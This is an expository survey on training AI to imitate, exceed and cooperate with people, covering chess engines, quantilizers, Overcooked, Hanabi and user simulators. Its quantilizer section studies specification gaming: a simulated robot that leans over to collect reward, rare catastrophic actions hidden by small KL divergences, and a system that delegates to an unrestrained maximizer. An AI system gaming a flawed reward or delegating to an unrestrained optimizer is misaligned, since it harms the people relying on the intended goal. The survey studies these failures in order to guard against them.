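Abreu and colleagues call this *skill denoising*, and they describe two other ways an imitator can outperform the people it copies. *Skill selection* works when people write mostly about what they know. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer who each know everything about their own field and nothing about the other's would each score 50% on a test that covers both fields equally. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the training text about law and the cryptographer wrote 90% of the text about cryptography, a perfect imitator would score 90%, even at a temperature of 1. This doesn't contradict the proof in *Transcendence*, which assumes that everyone is equally likely to have contributed to every subject.

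Skill selection can correct a popular misconception if the people who hold it seldom write about the subject, but not if they write about it constantly.

In *skill generalization*, a model combines knowledge that is spread across different people. One expert may know which town a composer came from, and another may know which country the town is in. A model trained on both may be able to name the composer's country, although neither expert could. Lowering the temperature cannot produce such an answer, because it only makes the model favor some of the answers that people already give.

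### Search that stays close to human play

A builder who can estimate how good each action is doesn't have to rely on its popularity. The difficulty is that choosing purely by value may produce behaviour that no longer looks human. *KL-regularized search* balances the two. It looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

Here τ is the human policy, usually a network trained by behaviour cloning, and *Q*(*a*) is the value that the search estimates for action *a*. The first sum is the expected value of the policy. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the policy and human behaviour, which is zero when they match and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets the price of departing from human behaviour. The solution is

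$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

so each action's human probability rises or falls according to its value. If people chose completely at random, this would be Boltzmann choice with β = 1/λ.

Suppose that in the chess position the player has a 60% chance of winning after A, 55% after B and 40% after C. With λ = 0.1, the search changes the human split to about 75/23/2, which is close to what a temperature of 0.5 produces. Now suppose that A is a trap, and the chances are 40% after A, 60% after B and 55% after C.

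| Method | A/B/C when A is best | A/B/C when A is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful imitation | 60/30/10 | 60/30/10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78/20/2 | 78/20/2 |
| KL-regularized search, λ = 0.1 | 75/23/2 | 18/68/14 |

The search can therefore correct a mistake that most people make, if its value estimates are right. It can also find the engine's move D, which none of the thousand players chose, if the human network gives D at least a small probability. Suppose the network gives D a probability of one in a thousand, and D wins 70% of the time in the version where A wins 60%. With λ = 0.1, the search would play D only about 0.3% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it would play D about 97% of the time and would no longer play much like a human.

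The tree search that Jacob and colleagues added to Maia approximately solves a problem of this kind, but measures the divergence in the opposite direction. At some settings, the network with search won more than 90% of its games against the same network without search, and also predicted human moves more accurately. In Go, the best setting raised accuracy in predicting professional moves from 57.8% to 58.5%. The researchers did not test these programs against people, but Allie's games on Lichess later showed that search that stays close to human play can produce well-matched opponents.

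They also tried the method in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move simultaneously and have to both cooperate and compete. They used the version that doesn't let players talk to one another. With λ = 0.1, their program predicted human moves about as well as plain imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much when it played against six copies of the imitator. With λ = 0.001, it predicted human moves less well than the imitator but better than ordinary search, and it also scored more than ordinary search.

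The penalty for unusual moves can raise a program's score in Diplomacy because a good move depends on what the other players will do. In games among a mixed group of eight programs, some of them trained on human play, the program with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% of the points. The same team's search without the penalty averaged 31.3%, and the imitator averaged 7.9%. Hu and colleagues later used the same approach to train partners for people in a cooperative card game.

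Carlson's Matilda uses search only to predict people's moves, so if strong players tend to fall for a trap, Matilda should learn to fall for it too. Carlson found that evaluations from Leela, which searches differently from Stockfish, reduced prediction error for players rated 2800 to 3000 by nearly as much as Stockfish's did, so the improvement doesn't depend on Stockfish in particular. Carlson's main results measure how well Matilda predicts moves, not how well it plays. A builder who wanted it to play better than people would have to change what its training rewards.

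### Quantilizers

All of this assumes that the estimates of value are roughly right. In chess they usually are, because an engine can judge most positions well. Elsewhere, a builder may leave something important out of the goal. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of a system that has the goal of making money on the stock market and no reason to avoid causing a crash. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* as a way to limit such accidents.

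A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as the actions people might take and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to its human probability. With *q* = 1, it imitates people faithfully. As *q* approaches zero, it always picks the action with the highest estimated value among those people might take.

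In the chess position where A is a trap, the moves rank B, C, A from best to worst. With *q* = 0.5, the quantilizer keeps all of B's 30%, all of C's 10%, and 10 of A's 60 percentage points. Dividing each by 0.5 gives 60% for B, 20% for C and 20% for A.

No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, because the quantilizer only discards actions and scales up the rest. That gives a limit on harm. Let *D*(*a*) be the human probability of an action and *c*(*a*) the harm it does that the goal leaves out, where *c*(*a*) is never negative. Then

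$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm from copying people}$$

If human traders would cause a crash once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would cause one at most once in a hundred thousand. The builder doesn't need to know which decisions cause crashes, or even that crashes are possible. Taylor also showed that a quantilizer achieves the most of any strategy that keeps expected harm within this limit.

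The limit applies to a single decision, and MIRI acknowledges in its summary that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and a person would take each step one time in ten. A person would then carry out the whole plan once in ten billion attempts. But a quantilizer that chooses one step at a time with *q* = 0.1 will take all ten steps if each one looks like the best available action.

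In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) identified another gap. The proof assumes that the written goal leaves out only harms, or at least that any benefits it leaves out are limited. But people also do useful things that nobody thinks to write down. Suppose half of their actions have an unrecorded benefit of 100 and the other half an unrecorded harm of 100, so that copying people does no harm on average. If the harmful half scores better on the written goal, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 will choose only harmful actions. Carey proves that only exact imitation offers any guarantee when the benefits and harms left out have no limit.

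Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed goals. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its reward for leaning forward. A program that maximized the reward learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the reward-maximizing program at all three intended tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the tested programs only approximated true quantilizers, because they learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

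### Closeness to human behaviour as a safeguard

Quantilizers and KL penalties both rely on the idea that human behaviour contains information that a written goal lacks. *When to use quantilization* argues that someone who specifies a goal may forget some failures, but shouldn't leave out the ones they often commit themselves. If people rarely do something, there may be a good reason, and a system that stays close to human behaviour will rarely do it either.

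*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has inspected the heap. Someone who searched the heap for the most extreme apple by a flawed measure might choose the rotten one every time.

MIRI's summary extends the argument to systems that might hand their work to a more dangerous system. A program that only has to do well enough could build another program that maximizes the goal without restraint. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people rarely would. But programmers run optimization software every day, so whether this counts as unusual depends on whose behaviour the quantilizer is built to imitate.

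The main objection to a KL penalty is that it limits the average departure from human behaviour, and a small average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose that people would take some catastrophic action once in a billion decisions, and a system takes it once in a thousand but otherwise behaves exactly as they do. The KL divergence is

$$0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-9}} + 0.999 \ln\frac{0.999}{1 - 10^{-9}} \approx 0.013$$

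Changing the chess split from 60/30/10 to 78/20/2 produces a divergence of about 0.09. By this measure, making a catastrophe a million times more likely is a much smaller change than avoiding some blunders at chess. A builder who checked only the average divergence would probably not notice the increased risk of catastrophe.

The system would still need a reason to take the action, such as a mistaken estimate that the action is extremely valuable. If estimated values can differ by at most *r*, KL-regularized search can make an action at most *e*<sup>r/λ</sup> times as likely as it is for people. If the values are chances of winning, which lie between 0 and 1, and λ = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. The factor has no upper limit if the estimates are unbounded. Carey similarly warns that methods that add an imitation score to a reward score can cause unlimited losses when the reward is wrong.

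A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could take the same catastrophic action at most once in a hundred million decisions, however valuable the action looked, because the limit applies to each action separately. This is the stronger safeguard where a single bad action would be intolerable. The limit reduces performance somewhat, because the quantilizer also misses most of the benefit of good actions that people rarely take.

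Both methods need an accurate model of how people behave, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such trusted distributions would come from. Rare actions are the hardest to estimate because they rarely appear in the data. If a network assigns a one-in-a-million probability to an action people would take once in a billion decisions, the quantilizer's limit for that action will be a thousand times too high. A good average score for predicting people would hardly reveal the error, as with rare blunders in chess.

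## Training AI partners for people who make mistakes

Planning for a perfect teammate is riskier than planning for a perfect opponent. An opponent's blunders only improve a chess engine's position, but a teammate's mistakes can ruin a shared plan. Suppose that two cooks can follow an ambitious plan that produces eight soups if both do their part, but only one if the second cook slips up. A simpler plan produces five soups whatever the second cook does. If the second cook slips up with probability *e*, the ambitious plan produces 8 − 7*e* soups on average, so it is better only when *e* is below about 43%. If an agent (a program that chooses actions) has only practised with a flawless partner, its training has never favoured the simpler plan.

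In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) drew this contrast between competition and cooperation. They asked whether *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, would produce good teammates as well as strong opponents.

An agent trained through self-play can also fail with a partner who makes no mistakes. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass on the left or the right, as long as they both choose the same side. An agent that trains with copies of itself settles on one side and may never learn to give way to somebody who prefers the other.

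### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks keep bumping into each other and another where neither cook can make a soup alone.

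The researchers trained their agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that lead to reward. Some agents practised with copies of themselves, some within a population of other agents, and some with a human model, which the researchers had built by behaviour cloning from games between pairs of people. The agents in this third group learned to earn as many points as they could with a partner that made human mistakes, rather than to imitate people themselves.

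The researchers had 12 to 17 human games for each kitchen. They used half to build a human model as a training partner and the other half to build a second model to stand in for a person during testing. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but poorly with the stand-in, often scoring no higher than an agent that simply imitated people. The agents trained with the first human model scored much higher with the stand-in.

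Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, and in some kitchens a person paired with it scored more than two people playing together. But the advantage was smaller than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learn to work around an agent's habits, which the stand-in could not do.

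Some of those habits were very rigid. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually moved in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and often adapted to the person's route.

These results have another possible explanation. The cloned model behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so it may have prepared the agent for a wider range of situations, whether or not it resembled people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained in a population had failed too. They suggested training one agent in many kitchens as a further test.

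### Partners trained without human data

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found that training with varied partners could do much to prepare an agent to work with people, even without human data. They trained 32 self-play agents separately so that they would develop different habits, and saved a copy of each before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96 copies. The early copies served as unskilled partners, although their mistakes did not come from humans.

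The new agent did much worse when it had practised only with fully trained partners, without these early copies. Paired with a stand-in cloned from human play, its team made 4.7 deliveries per game instead of 10.6. With an untrained partner, the team made 1.0 instead of 8.6.

The researchers also recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams scored highest with the agent trained with varied partners, and people preferred it to the others, including one trained with a model that imitated human play. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck'" until the participant moved.

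This is good evidence that an agent can learn to cope with human mistakes by training with partners that make other kinds of mistakes. It is weaker evidence against using human data, because the rival agent's human model was trained on half of a set of only five games per kitchen. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones. They also note that their method depends on knowing the correct reward. If people have goals that the reward omits, an agent trained without human data cannot discover them.

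A single human model may provide too little variety for training an AI partner. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes how people played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues released, including the one trained with a human model. If a person left plates on several counters, the agents could stop making progress even in the simplest kitchen. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down.

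Jha and colleagues found that self-play across many computer-generated kitchens helps an agent work with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the partners as well, using six agents and earlier copies of each. (This is Patrick Zhang, who did not work on Allie or *Transcendence*.) They also tested a simpler game, where two agents have to meet at the same place. With a new partner in a new layout, an agent trained only on varied layouts scored about half as much as one that had also practised with varied partners.

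They then tested six kinds of agent with 73 people in two of the original Overcooked kitchens. Their agent had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained specifically for them. It still scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

The agent also learned to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which partly depends on what its partner does. The researchers could use the agent's internal activity to estimate how well trained an AI partner was, and their estimates improved during the game. When they applied the same method to games with people, the results loosely matched how much Overcooked experience those people reported.

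In one situation, the agent's behaviour changed with its partner's skill. With a well-trained partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot, which was efficient as long as the partner brought another. With a poorly trained partner, it went to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that the team would finish at least one soup. This resembles the choice between the ambitious plan and the simple one, and the agent learned to make it without a model of human error. However, none of the six agents had trained on human data, so we cannot tell from the study whether a good human model would have helped further.

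Team scores can also miss changes in what people do. In an experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played Overcooked with an AI partner tended to take over the deliveries and leave the onions to the agent, with no observable change in performance. A builder should therefore record who does which job, especially if people are supposed to learn from the work or enjoy it.

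### A strong chess engine with a weak teammate

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, argue that training without human data will not be enough for tasks where a partner must understand exactly how people fall short of optimal behavior. Chess is a plausible example, since a position may be easy for an engine but too hard for an amateur.

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues studied two kinds of team chess in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). Each side had a strong engine and a much weaker partner, the Maia network trained on games by players rated about 1100. In the alternating format, a coin toss before every move decided which partner played it, and the two could not consult. In the piece-naming format, which people call "hand and brain", the engine chose a type of piece and Maia chose a move with it.

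The opposing team's strong engine was always Leela. The researchers estimated their version's rating at about 3050, far above any human's. They built three engines to rival it as a teammate.

The *tree* engine was Maia with search added. It explored continuations using Maia's own predictions and evaluations rather than a stronger engine's, so it favoured positions that a player like Maia could handle.

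The *expector* engine predicted its teammates' and opponents' likely moves. In the alternating format, it simulated the moves that would follow each of the four possible outcomes of the next two coin tosses, then chose the move with the best average chance of winning. Suppose one move gives the team a 90% chance if the strong engine plays next for its side but 50% if Maia does, while another gives 75% either way. Leela, which chooses moves as if it will make all of its side's later moves too, would pick the first, but the expector would pick the second because the first averages only 70%. In the piece-naming format, the expector averaged over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.

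The *attuned* engine was a copy of Leela that the researchers trained further on 10,000 games between teams that each paired Leela with Maia. It had no explicit model of its partner and learned instead from the results of those games.

The table gives each engine's score as a percentage, counting a draw as half a win. The researchers also tried Maia in the strong engine's role.

| Engine | Alternating, against Leela's team | Piece-naming, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess against Leela |
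|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Expector | 66.5 | about 56 | 14 |
| Attuned | 55 | about 56 | 12.5 or 4.5, depending on the format it trained for |
| Maia | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0 |

All three engines beat Leela's team in both formats, although Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. Maia did badly in the same role, so being weak and similar to the partner was not enough. The contrast was most striking for the tree engine, which won 60% of the points in the piece-naming format but almost none against Leela alone.

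To find out where the gains came from, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In the alternating format, the expector's moves reduced it by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the expector's partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. The partners were identical copies of Maia, so the expector gave up 0.21 points per move on its own play and gained 0.84 on its partner's.

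The expector gained part of this advantage by avoiding positions that its partner, Maia, would mishandle, even when a strong player could have won them. The rest came from making the opposing Maia play worse. The opposing Maia lost 1.38 points more on moves right after the expector's than on moves right after those of the expector's partner. Leela had no such effect on the Maia it faced.

To separate the two strategies, the researchers built one version of the expector that only set traps and another that only helped its partner. The trap-setting version scored 62.5% and the helping version scored 57%. An assistant that helps a person write a report has no weak opponent to trap, so the 57% is the better guide to how much this kind of planning might help it.

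The tree engine also relied on traps in the piece-naming format. Its choice of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse on average. But when that choice led Maia to switch to the move the engine had selected, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 when Leela's choice did the same.

These engines depended on a roughly accurate model of their partner. When the researchers replaced the weak players on both teams with the Maia trained on players rated 1900, the tree engine designed for the 1100 version dropped from 56.5% to 41.5% in the alternating format. The attuned engine dropped to 37.5% in the piece-naming format. But engines designed for the 1900 version still won when they played with the 1100 version. Hamade and colleagues suspect that engines designed for weak players take risks to set traps, which backfire when nobody falls for them. If so, a builder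 who is unsure of a partner's skill should probably overestimate it rather than underestimate it.

An approximate model of a player could still be useful. The expector played with models of 23 individual Lichess players, but planned as if each were the generic Maia with the nearest rating. Its median score was 53.3%. It was clearly ahead with 18 of the players, and neither side was clearly ahead with the other five.

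Hamade and colleagues also tried a weakened version of Stockfish that played about as well as the 1100 Maia. The expector and attuned engines designed for Maia both scored only 44% with this partner. The kind of mistakes a partner makes therefore matters as well as the number, which is a good reason to train with a faithful human model instead of a weakened strong program. However, every partner in these experiments was a program, and they leave tests with people to future work.

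Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, found a related problem with expert advice. They paired a Maia network with a version of Leela of similar strength and had a third program, the manager, choose between their moves when they disagreed. Against a weak Stockfish, Maia scored 40% alone and Leela 35%. The team scored up to 50% with a strong Stockfish as the manager. It scored 54% with a manager that had learned only from the team's results and was not shown the two suggested moves.

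The strong Stockfish would have scored 94% if it had played the games itself. But as a manager, it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela had to. The trained manager lost its advantage when its two players were less evenly matched. When Leela was moderately stronger than Maia, the strong Stockfish was the better manager, and when the gap was larger, neither manager improved on Leela alone.

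### Helping someone build a house

A partner may also have to work out what the other person is trying to do. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person sees the plan of a house and starts building it, and the assistant has to infer the plan from what the person does. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. The pair gains a point for each correct change to the building and loses a point for each wrong one.

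An ordinary reinforcement-learning method failed to train an assistant to help a person build a house. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the finished house and the person's next action, and uses those predictions to search for helpful actions. With a simulated person, its assistant built 27% of the house, while the best assistant trained with the ordinary method built 7%.

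Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models for the role of the simulated person in training. Two learned to build efficiently without any human data. Three were trained by behaviour cloning on 18 building sessions by five people. The last three combined the cloned models with KL-regularized search, which balances an action's value against how likely people are to choose it. The table shows the two efficient builders and the most accurate model of each of the other two kinds. The second column converts each model's average log probability into the typical probability it gave to what a person did when building alone.

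| Human model | Probability of the person's action | House built after 10 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder, reinforcement learning | 1 in 200,000 | 99% | 100% |
| Efficient builder, learning with search | 1 in 940 | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 15% | 41% | 71% |
| Behaviour cloning with search | 14% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

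The game has just over 20,000 possible actions, so a model that gave every action the same probability would have predicted people better than the first efficient builder did. That builder's training was meant to approximate Boltzmann choice. But both efficient builders had nearly finished the house after five minutes, when people had built 42% of it. The blocks can also be placed in many equally good orders, and training a program only to build quickly doesn't steer it toward the order that people would choose.

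The cloned model predicted people best but built too slowly when it worked alone. Small prediction errors took it into situations that its training data didn't cover, where it made further errors. These were the network's mistakes, not the builders'. Adding search corrected enough of them to bring the model close to people's speed, but made its predictions slightly less accurate. With a weaker pull towards the cloned model, it built faster than people at first, and with a stronger pull it built more slowly.

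Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The models that combined cloning and search produced the best assistants overall, and the efficient builders produced the worst.

Finally, 16 people each built the same house once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human helper. AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of blocks people had to place or break. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others.

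The study was small, but it shows that an assistant trained with a simulated person can help real people. It does not show which human model is best for training such assistants, because people tried only one of the eight that the researchers trained.

### Flaws in the human model

An agent that practises with a human model learns to do whatever works with that model, including things that would not work with a person. A cloned model is reliable only in situations like those in its data, and the agent encounters many others during reinforcement learning. If the model happens to respond well to a strange move that no person would understand, the agent will learn to make it.

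Carroll and colleagues replaced the trained agent with a planning program and found that a small inaccuracy in its model of its partner can matter a lot. The program did well when that model was an exact copy of the stand-in, but it got stuck in loops when they gave it the other cloned model, which was built from different games by the same kind of players.

Hu and colleagues tried to prevent such failures in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in order, for up to 25 points. A hint says only which cards have a certain colour or number, so players rely on shared conventions to guess what else it means. When an agent plays with a human model, it can easily invent conventions that no person would recognize.

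Hu and colleagues trained a model to imitate human players, using about 235,000 online games. Two copies of the model averaged 19.7 points when playing together. An agent trained in the usual way to play with this model averaged 23.2 points with it, which the researchers considered suspiciously high for a team with such a weak player.

"Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning" changes the usual method, starting with a better human model. It uses KL-regularized search to generate games by stronger but still human-like players, then trains the model on those games. Varying how closely the search keeps to human play gives the model a range of skill levels.

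Their second change was to penalize the agent during training for actions that people rarely take. It chose the action *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a)$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected score and τ(*a*) is the probability that the cloned model gives to the action. They set λ to 0.1. Suppose people would give one hint half of the time and another once in 10,000 games. The penalties differ by 0.1 × ln 5,000, or about 0.85 points, so the agent will give the odd hint only if it expects to gain more than that. A trick that exploits a small quirk of the model is then unlikely to be worthwhile, but the agent can still make an unusual move that is much better.

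The third change added search during real games to catch serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations. The search overrode the trained agent's choice only when another action looked much better.

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 players, from newcomers to experts, and had each play one game with the new agent, one with the usual kind and one with a human expert they didn't know. The average scores were 17.2, 16.7 and 14.5, respectively. The difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance, and with one game per player, even the lead over human experts is uncertain.

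In a second experiment, expert players alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points with the new agent and 21.2 with the usual one, and got perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games, respectively. Both differences were in the direction the researchers had predicted but fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.097 and 0.058). Hu and colleagues tested all three changes together, so we also can't tell which of them helped.

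Their method needs a great deal of human data, which is available for few other tasks. Yang and colleagues proposed a method for Overcooked that needs less of it. They first trained a network to play well in many kitchens and then trained it further on a small number of human games. They reasoned that people play more like experts than like a random program, so a network that already knows how to make soup can use the limited human data to learn how people fall short of expert play.

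The resulting human models were more competent and worked in kitchens that were not in their training data. Agents trained with these models did better than any others in the comparison, while agents trained with ordinary cloned models did worse than self-play agents. Training with a poor human model can therefore be worse than training without one, though Yang and colleagues tested their agents only with simulated people.

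Carroll and colleagues also suggest collecting new data as training proceeds. People would play with the current version of the agent, and the researchers would add those games to the data and retrain the human model. The new games would include people's responses to the agent's strange moves, which are missing from games between two people.

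## Simulating users, students and research participants

Developers who build a chatbot for a shoe shop would ideally test it on hundreds of customers. Because recruiting people is slow and expensive, they often tell a language model that it is a customer who wants to return a pair of shoes, and let it talk to the chatbot. A program that plays the human side of a conversation is called a *user simulator*. Developers also use simulators to train assistants, and some researchers hope to replace students and volunteers in experiments with language models.

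Most user simulators are language models already trained to be good assistants, and that training makes it harder for them to imitate users. They have learned to write complete, orderly, polite messages and to keep going until the task is done, whereas customers type as little as they can, omit facts the shop needs, change their minds and leave without saying goodbye.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measured how much assistant behavior remains when a model plays a user. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, answered its own question 61% of the time when playing the user. When the assistant suggested changing the subject, GPT-4o dropped its original request 29% of the time. It also hardly ever ended a conversation where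 the real user had.

The researchers had told GPT-4o to keep its messages short, spread its request over several turns and make occasional typos. A program that detects AI-written text still gave the model's messages an average 3% likelihood of being human, compared with 90% for messages from real users. Although GPT-4o is a more capable assistant than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it simulated users better on only two of six tests.

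### Training a model on the user's side

Naous and colleagues built UserLM by behaviour cloning, with users as the demonstrators. They started with WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and removed near-duplicates, leaving about 384,000 conversations. GPT-4o then summarised what each user wanted in one line, without the details. They trained UserLM to predict each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker when the user had left.

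UserLM was given a vague summary of the goal because it could not be directed to a particular task without one, and would only have repeated the details of a fully specified goal. It also predicted people better when its training started from a language model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, answered its own question only 6% of the time, and the detector gave its messages an 80% likelihood of being human-written. Its opening messages were as varied as those of real users.

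The researchers then had GPT-4o, as the assistant, help different simulated users with 65 maths word problems and short programs. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. UserLM repeated itself more, and its conversations varied more in length.

Some of this drop may have little to do with realism. UserLM passed on about 77% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and an assistant can't solve a problem without the numbers it needs. UserLM also added demands that weren't in the task, such as a ban on Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions. Real users do both, but none attempted these 65 tasks, so we don't know how often they would have. The experiment shows that an assistant's score depends heavily on who plays the user, but not that 57.4% is the right score.

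### Changing only the simulator

A realistic simulator may not produce a better assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulator used.

The four main simulators were all built on the same 14-billion-parameter language model. The simplest was instructed to role-play a user with a certain goal. The second did the same but began each conversation with a real user's opening message. The third received a randomly chosen *persona*, a short description of a type of user, such as an impatient one who expects quick answers. The fourth was the only one the researchers trained further, using the users' messages in WildChat, much as Naous and colleagues had done.

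The assistant could not see the simulated user's goal and had to work it out during a conversation of up to five turns. Two other language models, which could see the goal, scored the whole conversation, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to get higher scores.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, participants saw two unnamed assistants' replies side by side and chose the better one. They chose the assistant trained with the simplest role-player over the starting assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose the assistant trained with the fitted simulator over the starting assistant 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. The margin of error was about four percentage points.

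The researchers compared more simulators on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real WildChat users. Other language models checked each answer against a list of requirements. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the starting assistant.

| Simulator used in training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing, real opening message | 59.9% | – |
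| Role-playing, persona | 61.3% | – |
| Role-playing, persona, newer 32-billion-parameter model | 63.3% | – |
| Fitted to real users, 7 billion parameters | 67.9% | – |
| Fitted to real users, 14 billion parameters | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Fitted to real users, 32 billion parameters | 75.0% | – |

Personas helped, but the assistant trained with them lost to the one trained with the fitted simulator 58.5% of the time and did only about as well as the one trained with real opening messages. A larger, newer role-playing model brought no statistically significant improvement, but enlarging the fitted simulator to 32 billion parameters clearly did. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger fitted model captures more of what people do.

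A developer who tested the two assistants only with the simplest role-player as the user would have missed the difference between them. In that test, the assistant trained with the role-player scored 88.5 out of 100, and the one trained with the fitted simulator scored 88.7. With the fitted simulator as the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. The gap was similar with another simulator, fitted to later conversations, that neither assistant was trained with.

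Even the harder test overrated the role-player's assistant. That assistant scored 72.9, 12 points better than the starting assistant, but people had no preference between the two. The tasks were different, but the result suggests that developers should be wary of improvements that only language models have judged.

The fitted simulator helped most with creative writing, role-playing and editing, where a good answer depends on what the user wants. In maths and coding, the difference between the assistant trained with it and the one trained with the simplest role-player was not statistically significant. These tasks usually have a correct answer, so success depends more on the assistant's ability to solve the problem. This is compatible with the sharp fall in maths and coding scores in the UserLM result, because realistic users may make such problems harder to solve, although practising with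 them does not teach an assistant the underlying skills.

The assistants had only 3 billion parameters, or 1.5 billion in a second set of experiments, so the benefit could be larger or smaller for far bigger commercial models. All the human data came from WildChat, and so does WildBench, which may therefore favour a simulator fitted to WildChat users. The test with people avoids that problem, but it covered only writing and only the simplest role-player, so we have no direct evidence of how people would rate the assistant trained with personas.

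This is still the best evidence that the choice of simulator affects real users, because the training was otherwise the same. It also resembles the findings on game-playing partners, where variety helped but a good model of people could help further.

### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

A simulated customer can write convincingly and still make decisions that real customers would not. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which businesses tried to persuade users of a mobile app to leave their contact details. Real users left them in 51% of the test conversations. When models played the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left them in 6% and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro in 80%. Three models designed for role-playing ranged from 10% to 26%.

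The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the users' messages. When people were shown a real conversation and a simulated one, they correctly picked out the human 62% of the time, compared with over 98% when general-purpose models simulated the user. By that measure, the imitation worked quite well, but this simulator left its contact details in only 12% of conversations.

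TRACER adds a second stage, in which the simulator holds whole conversations with a fixed assistant and learns by reinforcement learning to follow the course of the real ones. Another language model had rated the real user's interest at each turn. TRACER produces its own ratings as it goes, and gets a reward if its final level of interest matches the real user's. A second reward compares the two sequences of ratings. Leaving out a factor that discourages flat sequences, it is

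$$\exp\left[-\alpha\,\frac{D + \beta\,|T^* - T|}{T}\right]$$

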